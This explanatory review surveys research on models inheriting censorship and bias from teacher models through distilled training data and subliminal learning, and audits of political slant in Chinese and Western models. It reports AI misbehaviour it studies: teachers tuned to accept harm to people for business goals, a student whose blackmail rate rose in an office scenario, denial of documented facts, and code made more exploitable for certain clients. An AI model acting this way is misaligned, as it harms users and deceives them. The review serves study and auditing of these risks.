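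To test how many censored answers it takes to make a student model censor, they added varying numbers of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a reasoning dataset of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. With ten added answers, about 1% of the data, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%. Ten copies of one fixed refusal sentence had a stronger effect than ten varied answers, raising the rate to 98.5%.

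The 30 added answers changed the student's scores on mathematics and science tests by only a few points, so a company that checked only performance could easily miss the added answers. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that weren't in the added examples. Naseh and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a Llama student, which might need more examples if Qwen had already learned the official position on Taiwan in its earlier training.

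### Social bias in synthetic data

Developers increasingly use models to write training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mention a culture-specific model for which synthetic text made up more than half of the fine-tuning data. They studied what happens when such text is biased. If D₀ is the real data and Dₐ the generated data, the share of generated data is

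γ = |Dₐ| / (|D₀| + |Dₐ|)

They set γ at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For gender, they used 3,600 training examples about six professions, with prompts that told the model to write biased biographies in various ways. Adding the generated biographies made the fine-tuned model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men.

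The largest disparities in hiring recommendations came from biographies that the researchers had requested without any gender cues. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of gender balance in the biographies the model wrote when it wasn't asked for balance.

Cultural bias had mixed effects. Performance at detecting misogyny and homophobia fell as the share of biased data grew. On tasks less directly related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech in general, a share of 10 or 20% improved performance. When the researchers repeated the cycle of generating data and training on it, the disparities grew, and performance eventually fell for the majority groups too.

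In these experiments the model learned from its own writing, so they show how a model can amplify its own bias more than how one developer's model affects another's. Li and colleagues left training on other models' data for future work. In most conditions they also asked the model for biased text, so a company that asked for ordinary CVs would probably see a smaller effect. They tried to reduce the effect with warning labels, masking words that identify groups, and a training loss that pulls generated text closer to real text. Each helped in some cases, but none worked across all the tasks and biases.

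*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used separate teacher and student models, and found that the choice of prompts and generating model both affect which traits a student acquires. Its benchmarks included Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. But the students' safety scores worsened in much the same way whichever data they had trained on, so fine-tuning itself may cause some of the damage.

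### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered hidden transfer in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it on open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell a model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, which leaves 10,000 lists with no mention of cats. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, in some cases it says "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

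Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more animals, including wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the best student in their standard setup mentioned them in 50.4%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. On any input x, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error as the loss, its own weights change by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between the student's change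 and the teacher's is therefore proportional to

Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|²

Because a square can't be negative, copying the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves the student at least slightly towards that change. If the two models start from different weights, the square becomes a product of two different quantities, which can be positive or negative. The argument covers one small step and doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer.

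The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA and varied its rank, which determines how many trainable weights it adds. The wolf preference was 20.8% at rank 8, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the model's weights, subliminal learning disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. At rank 32, removing Qwen's default system prompt from the test lowered the wolf rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

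The effect also occurs without LoRA, so calling it an artifact of LoRA goes too far. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open research model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in two open models to a single vector added to the model's internal activations.

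### Whether the two models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this condition more thoroughly with versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than did every control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

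| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model. It is then usually tiny, though the largest increase between models that shared neither was 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would normally avoid.

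Number lists are unusual training data, and much real distillation gives the student more information than the teacher's finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in this setting for students that shared the teacher's starting model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

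Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities contain information about bears, even though the text never mentions them. At each position, the teacher may give "bear" a slightly higher probability than an ordinary model would, and the student learns to do the same. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished when the teacher was a small Pythia model and the student a larger one. A company that filters only the text would miss these raised probabilities. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals in small models, so they're a better guide to the mechanism than to how much social bias would transfer in a product.

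### Ordinary answers can carry a disposition

Worked answers to ordinary questions can carry much more of a teacher's habits than lists of numbers can. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B into two teachers, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people to meet a business goal and one that tended to avoid such risks. Both teachers then solved the same science and mathematics questions step by step. The researchers kept only the questions that both had answered correctly and trained student models on the solutions.

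They tested the students on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its task and human safety. Here is how often each model avoided the harm:

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

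Dividing the students' gap by the teachers' gives a transfer slope of 0.88 for Qwen2.5 and 0.75 for Granite, an IBM model from a different family. Both slopes are high, given that the training data was about science. But when the teachers were made from a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed from each other, even though the teachers' own gap was 27 points. So the strength of hidden transfer depends on the teacher as well as on whether the student is related to it. Tang and Yen didn't find out why.

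The two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of the tokens in the solutions, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding those tokens from training cut Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5 and Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random tokens made little difference. Having another model rewrite the solutions didn't remove the effect. Later preference training made the students more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of an ordinary Qwen teacher.

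Other studies report transfer between unrelated models through everyday text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student share a model, but that a broad range of questions can make it possible across different models. It cites Draganov and colleagues, who had a biased teacher write open-ended answers and then filtered out mentions of the bias. The remaining data still passed the bias between families such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT, an effect they call phantom transfer.

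It's less clear how hidden these biases are. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) identified them with simple text embeddings, which suggests that the wording still contained traces of the subject. For instance, after a filter had deleted every "London", a fondness for the city might survive in frequent references to rain and fish and chips, which would be overt content that the filter had missed.

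A student model can learn which company made its teacher. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a model called itself Claude in 2.8% of answers after tuning on human-written responses, and in 53 to 54% after tuning on responses from two of Anthropic's Claude models. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little such effect.

### A finance student with a censored teacher

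*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), from the San Francisco company CTGT, tests whether a model that learns financial reasoning from another model also picks up its political censorship. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When GPT-OSS made a mistake, the company trained it on a corrected continuation of the reasoning. DeepSeek wrote the continuation in one version of the experiment, and GPT-OSS wrote its own after receiving a hint in another.

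The researchers then asked the models 152 matched pairs of questions. Each pair had a question about a subject that is sensitive in China and a similar control question about another country. For example, they paired Taiwan with Kosovo, and Tiananmen with the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, South Korea. Half the pairs were about politics and half about politically sensitive economic events. Four models from different American companies (xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The matched gap is the average score on the Chinese subject minus the score on its control. The researchers ran the teacher on their own machines, so that filters added by a hosting company couldn't affect its answers.

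One pair concerned famines. DeepSeek attributed the famine during China's Great Leap Forward to bad weather and mismanagement, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. When asked about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. CTGT reports the scores for this example on a reversed scale, where higher means more open. The judges gave DeepSeek's answer about the Great Leap Forward 35, 30, 40 and 8, and its answer about the Holodomor 72, 90, 90 and 74. The student's answer about the Great Leap Forward named collectivisation, the People's Communes and inflated grain quotas, and scored between 87 and 100.

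On the political pairs, where higher scores mean more censorship, the results were:

| Model | Chinese subject | Control | Matched gap | Valid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-taught | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 73 |
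| GPT-OSS-20B, untouched | 28.35 | 30.32 | +3.74 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, self-taught | 28.02 | 29.58 | −3.16 | 33 |

The student's gap was slightly below that of the untouched GPT-OSS, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If a tenth of the difference between DeepSeek and the untouched GPT-OSS had transferred, the student's gap would have been about 5. This is good evidence that the finance training didn't transfer a large amount of political censorship.

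The rows for the 20-billion-parameter model are unreliable. Subtracting 30.32 from 28.35 gives −1.97, but the table lists a gap of +3.74. Fewer than half the pairs were valid, so the averages may include answers whose partners were missing. These rows also don't include a student taught by DeepSeek. The article's summary presents +45.45 as the figure for all 152 pairs, but the teacher's gap across all of them was +32.02.

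The pooled figures imply a gap of about 19 points for the teacher on the economic pairs, and roughly 6 or 7 for all three 120-billion-parameter models. The untouched GPT-OSS was not trained on DeepSeek's answers in this experiment, so its gap on these pairs probably arose because the Chinese questions were harder to answer openly than their controls. This may also explain some of the teacher's gap.

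CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models, although Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that these don't use Chinese models. The company published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test. It also checked the judges' scores against 96 human scores and found a correlation of 0.948.

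Some press coverage reversed the finding. The Swedish article *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI") (Staunstrup, 2026) cited the CTGT study as evidence that a model trained on a Chinese model's answers can inherit Chinese censorship. Semafor described the result correctly, but its headline is also misleading, because GPT-OSS didn't have DeepSeek's censorship before the training, so there was nothing to undo.

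### Why censorship transferred in one experiment and not in another

CTGT's training was unlikely to transfer censorship through either channel. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, on the technology forum Hacker News, the company's founder Cyril Gorlla (posting as cgorlla) said that the data contained nothing sensitive about China, which rules out copying of overt content. He also said that research on subliminal learning predicts no transfer between models with different starting weights, as these two had.

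The training was also very small. A commenter on the post quoted CTGT's article as listing 220 training prompts and 176 examples for the on-policy training, which covered only the next 100 tokens after each mistake. GPT-OSS improved as much from its own corrections as from DeepSeek's, so it may have learned little that was specific to DeepSeek.

A broader set of questions gave the opposite result. In an informal research post, *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 general prompts and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the answers. He then asked the models 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and measured how often they denied documented facts. The untrained Llama denied about 1% of the facts, the trained Llama about 35%, and Qwen itself about 44%. A classifier had flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive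 about China, and removing them didn't reduce the denials.

The two models came from different companies, so different starting weights do not reliably protect a model from a censored teacher. Conmy doesn't know how the censorship was passed on. Follow-up work suggests that more general political content in the answers may be responsible. If so, the transfer happened partly through the visible content of the answers, and the filter was set to remove the wrong subject.

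The type of student probably matters as well. Llama-3.2-3B had only been pretrained, so Qwen's answers taught it how to respond to almost every kind of question. GPT-OSS had already been through post-training, and a few hundred finance exercises were unlikely to change how it talked about Tiananmen. Post-training doesn't fully protect a model, though. In another of Conmy's experiments, Nvidia's post-trained Nemotron model was trained on Gemma's answers to general prompts, after which its rate of blackmail in a contrived office scenario rose from about 5% to 26%.

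Conmy's result is also consistent with *R1dacted*, because the two studies counted different things. A student's long, reasoned answer denying that a massacre happened would raise Conmy's score but not the censorship rate that Naseh and colleagues measured. Until someone tests DeepSeek's six students for denied facts, their low censorship rates are only weak evidence that they lack this subtler slant.

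Replacing a teacher's answers seems to work better for developers than deleting them. Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the general ones. The student denied 48% of the facts after training on Qwen's answers to these prompts, but only about 5% after training on answers from Gemma, a more honest teacher on these subjects. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar pattern in a pretrained Gemini model trained on another Gemini model's answers. The student's answers expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Deleting the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect, but using another teacher's answers to those prompts removed the doubt. Blackmail followed the same pattern, but the student's tendency to express distress depended little on which teacher it had.

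The most important missing test is to train a student from the censored teacher's own model family. CTGT planned to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student, but the fact that DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen are both Chinese doesn't mean they share starting weights. Conmy found that the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B already had a good deal of censorship, so the researchers would also have to measure the student's censorship before training it.

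A better experiment would start the student from DeepSeek's own pretrained weights and train it only on finance answers. It would also need a second teacher without the censorship, as in Tang and Yen's comparison of opposite dispositions. R1 already has such a counterpart in R1-1776, which the American company Perplexity made by retraining R1 to answer political questions. If both versions solved the same finance problems and their students then differed on Tiananmen, the difference could only have come from the finance answers.

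## Audits of released models: political censorship stored in the weights

DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, the censored teachers in those distillation experiments, are also the open-weight models whose political answers researchers have studied most. Most slants are hard to audit because nobody has agreed on what a fair model would write about nurses or foreign diplomas. Chinese political censorship is easier to audit because the law requires some of the omissions, and activists and academics have spent years recording which articles and web pages the government removes. An auditor can turn those records into questions, ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions, and count the answers that leave something out.

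### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

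It's less clear that the Measures apply to published weights. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Under a literal reading, a company that only uploaded weights for foreign developers wouldn't have to follow Article 4. Pan and Xu write in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that every Chinese model needs government approval before release, but the Measures' text is narrower.

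The exemption probably matters little in practice, because Alibaba and DeepSeek also run chatbots in China, and training one compliant model is cheaper than maintaining an uncensored one for export. The regulator has also asked for changes beyond the finished services. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which the developer Baichuan dropped questionable data sources and two other companies improved their systems for blocking political content. Changes to the training data affect the weights and so reach everyone who downloads them, while a blocking system may affect only the service it runs on.

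### Filters on a service and omissions in the weights

A company that hosts a chatbot can screen the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Pan and Xu found that some questions on Baidu's Ernie Bot triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and then the whole conversation disappeared. A developer who downloads a model's weights does not get these filters, so anything the model still omits on the developer's own computer comes from its training.

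Quite a lot of censorship remains in the released weights. When CTGT ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own machines, the model still scored 45 points higher for censorship on Chinese political subjects than on matched foreign ones. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 generation in May 2025 and found that the open-weight versions generally censored criticism of China. The hosted Qwen-Max also returned many errors, which suggests a separate filter on the service. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, a Chinese-language review of research on Qwen by the anoni.net community (2026), summarises these results. ChinaTalk found that older models from Alibaba and Baichuan sometimes answered differently on Hugging Face than on Chinese platforms, while DeepSeek's followed the Party line on both.

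A developer can't simply switch off a model's political censorship, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

A model can omit an event because it never learned about it, or because post-training taught it not to write about something it had learned. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed accounts of many protests from the Chinese web, so pretraining on that text leaves gaps in what a model knows.

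A model may omit information by refusing to answer, avoiding the subject, or stating something false. Pan and Xu give examples of each from Chinese models. One replied that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Another described internet censorship as managing the internet in accordance with the law and never mentioned the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A third identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

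For someone building a product, refusals are the least dangerous of these because they are easy to notice. A recruiter will see that something is wrong if the recruitment company's tool refuses to summarise the CV of someone who organised protests in Hong Kong, but may never find out if the tool writes a fluent summary that leaves out those two years of her career.

### One hundred and forty-five questions

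Pan and Xu published their study in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones the questions, mostly in both Chinese and English, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations for nearly all the models.

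In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The results on accuracy are more mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM both had 8.3%, which is within the 6 to 10% range of the American models. But Baichuan's model answered only 40% of the questions. If these rates are shares of all the questions, about a fifth of the answers Baichuan's model gave were completely inaccurate, compared with about a third of DeepSeek's. The automated accuracy scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, so differences of a few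 points are not reliable.

Chinese training text is one of several possible explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If it were the cause, refusals should be far more common in Chinese than in English. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a model uses the same weights for both languages, so slanted Chinese text could affect its English answers too.

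The gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which cover subjects that people can discuss publicly in China. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have done badly on these questions, so the smaller gap is stronger evidence that the developers restricted particular subjects.

The timing of the models' releases is also consistent with an effect of regulation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But one model is not much evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

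They also accessed the models through hosted interfaces, so their results combine the effects of the weights and any filters. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to the models that developers download now.

### What DeepSeek's reasoning contains and its answer leaves out

R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so researchers can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China.

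Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. Four of these returned the message "Content Exists Risk", which plainly came from a filter on the service. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic but the final answer contained none. These answers were most common on legal institutions, politics and history. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming.

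An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have missed most of the censorship. But the question already contained the topic's words, so R1 could repeat them in its reasoning without having learned much about the event. An answer can also discuss the topic without using those words.

Qiu and colleagues then tried to estimate what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and compared V3's text with R1's actual answers. R1's answers were less likely than V3's to contain words such as "government", "transparency" and "facts", and more likely to contain words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

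The comparison with V3 is less convincing because V3 may itself be censored, which would hide some omissions. V3 also received the reasoning as a prompt, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. That would explain why the word most often missing from R1's answers was the Chinese for "review" or "comment". The researchers used DeepSeek's hosted service, so they couldn't tell whether the weights or a filter caused the omissions. Repeating the test on downloaded weights would show which.

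### The audits of autumn 2026

Newer Chinese models differ widely. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of questions for the evaluation company Vals AI. He scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to 1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sided with government authority on questions of value.

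DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the strongest pro-China lean. But GLM-5.3 Flash, another Chinese model, answered "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the main areas. Ozerov's chart seems to list models from most to least pro-China, with the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refuse to answer and instead endorse the official position. DeepSeek's latest model is an exception and refuses often, so its score depends on how the auditor counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100, endorses the official position on 20 (scored +1) and criticises it on 20 (scored −1). Its average is 0 if refusals score 0, but 0.6 if each refusal counts as pro-China and scores +1. Vals AI lets readers choose between these methods, which is better than publishing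 a single score without showing how refusals were counted.

The lean also depends on how a developer uses the model. Answers were generally less favourable to China when a model was told that a US company had deployed it, or when a Chinese model ran inside software for coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models' reasoning then mentioned more often what response was expected. A developer who wants to know how a product will behave therefore has to test it with its real prompt and output format.

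The German company Aleph Alpha reported a worse result in September. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the study, describes 967 hand-picked questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 17% to 41% of them. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70%, and the French model Mistral Small to 92%.

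Claude also missed the standard nearly a third of the time, so Aleph Alpha's measure presumably counts some answers that have nothing to do with Chinese censorship. The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that didn't concern China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

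In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and described the model as programmed for censorship. This one example can't show how often Qwen, a family of hundreds of models, omits such things. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that 89.8% of the answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were censored or aligned with the Party on a set of 500 questions written by Luria's company, Hirundo. On the same set, the figure for Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder was 46.6%.

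Two more audits tested the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The company Interpretic AI used Pan and Xu's questions, and Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) used 803 prompts of its own.

| Audit | Questions | What counts against the model | Result for Chinese models | Auditor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozerov, for Vals AI | Hundreds, in five languages | A pro-China lean | Wide variation | Evaluates models |
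| Aleph Alpha, as told by Jarvis AI | 967 | Any answer that isn't balanced | 59% to 83% of answers | Sells "sovereign" AI to governments and firms |
| Hirundo, as told by Luria | 500 | Censored or Party-aligned answers | 46.6% and 89.8% for two Qwen models | Corrects models for clients |
| Interpretic, as told by anoni.net | 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | Censored answers | 86.7% for Qwen3.8-27B | Publishes a corrected model |
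| Nous Research | 803, in English | Adopting the Chinese government's position | 22% for Qwen3.8-27B | Publishes a corrected model |

The last two rows differ by a factor of four for the same Qwen3.8-27B weights, and neither figure is a general censorship rate for the model. Language probably explains part of the difference. The questions matter too, because Pan and Xu chose subjects that the government is known to suppress, while Nous Research's prompts cover seven categories of values. Interpretic also counts a refusal as censorship, although a refusal doesn't adopt anybody's position.

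Nearly all the auditors have something to gain from a bad result. Aleph Alpha competes with Chinese developers, and Hirundo, Interpretic and Nous Research all offer a remedy. Aleph Alpha scored the answers with its own automated system, and Interpretic used an unnamed language model. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's or Interpretic's measurements, and no response from the Qwen team. Still, Pan and Xu, who don't sell models, also found a large difference between Chinese and American models. I doubt that the whole effect is marketing, but I would not base a procurement rule on any single percentage.

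### Slant in American and European models

American models also answer questions about China differently depending on the language of the question. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports two audits in which commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed this pattern, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*. Ozerov found the same pattern in most of the models he tested, though the difference was much larger in Chinese models.

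No Chinese law binds OpenAI or Anthropic when they train a model, so the likely cause of a Chinese government slant in their models is the training text. Chinese state media publish a great deal that is free to copy, and much of it ends up in training data. A developer can introduce a government's slant unintentionally by collecting whatever text is available in a language.

The direction of the language effect isn't settled for every subject. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and in English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and models from Alibaba and Moonshot also did slightly worse in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suggests that these companies deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers.

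Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. Even if all four of DeepSeek's extra failures were on questions it had passed in Chinese, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, by an exact test. Using Traditional Chinese, which is written mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, may also have raised the Chinese scores. Ozerov found slightly fewer pro-China answers in Traditional than in Simplified Chinese.

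Ko's scoring also required answers to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Taiwan governs itself, but its sovereignty is disputed, so an answer that neutrally described both sides' claims could fail. Among the Western models, GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, Llama 3.3 passed nine in each, and Gemini 3 Pro passed nine in Chinese and ten in English.

Other audits of Western models compare political leaders rather than languages. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes research in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reported a similar result. The comparisons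 are imperfect because the leaders differ in many ways besides their system of government, and the web contains far more open criticism of politicians in countries with a free press. But a refusal from an American model is as unhelpful as one from a Chinese model to a user who wants a critical assessment of Xi.

On domestic politics, audits most often find that models lean left. Ko cites Chen and colleagues, who compared models' predicted votes with real votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. He also cites Peng and colleagues, who tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most leaned left or centre-left. Whether a model was open made little difference. An auditor can use the historical record to correct a factual error, such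 as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, but must first choose a population to compare the model's opinions with before measuring a political lean.

### Code written for different clients

Hirundo's main experiment tested whether political training affects work that isn't political. The company ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on its own machines and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase in the system prompt that said whom the code was for changed. Hirundo then tested each finished application with BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that runs ready-made exploits against the code.

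At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the applications built for a US defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one. Nearly half the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read every other user's secrets, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client. Adding an instruction to write secure code didn't help the US contractor. With that instruction, 74% of its applications were open to attack, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

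*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) repeats Hirundo's figure of 19%, which is the relative increase from 59% to 70%. The absolute difference is 11 percentage points. Hirundo built 190 applications for each contractor. If both percentages are shares of those 190, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from less than 2 points to nearly 21.

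According to anoni.net, Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. The statistical test is still valid for that task if the main runs didn't include any results from those trials, but the typical gap across programming tasks is probably smaller.

Earlier tests found larger effects. Luria cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that works for the US government, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, at 130%. Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, which may be one reason its figure is so much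 lower. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* warns buyers that running each prompt only once does not measure a model's usual behaviour.

None of this shows that anyone planted the weakness. Hirundo says it can't tell, and *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen's summary of its study, also says there is no proof of intent. Antipov (2026) describes a dispute among researchers over the question in the Russian article *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* ("Hidden communism in lines of code or ordinary clumsiness?"). Small models write a lot of insecure code whoever the user is. The words "US defence contractor" might lead a model to attempt a more complex application, with more room for mistakes, or post-training on political subjects might have side effects that nobody at Alibaba knew about.

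Hirundo didn't test a non-Chinese model of similar size. If an American model also wrote weaker code for one contractor than another, the political explanation would be much less convincing. Booz Allen tested only one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, which can't provide this comparison because it was far more capable than Qwen3-Coder-30B.

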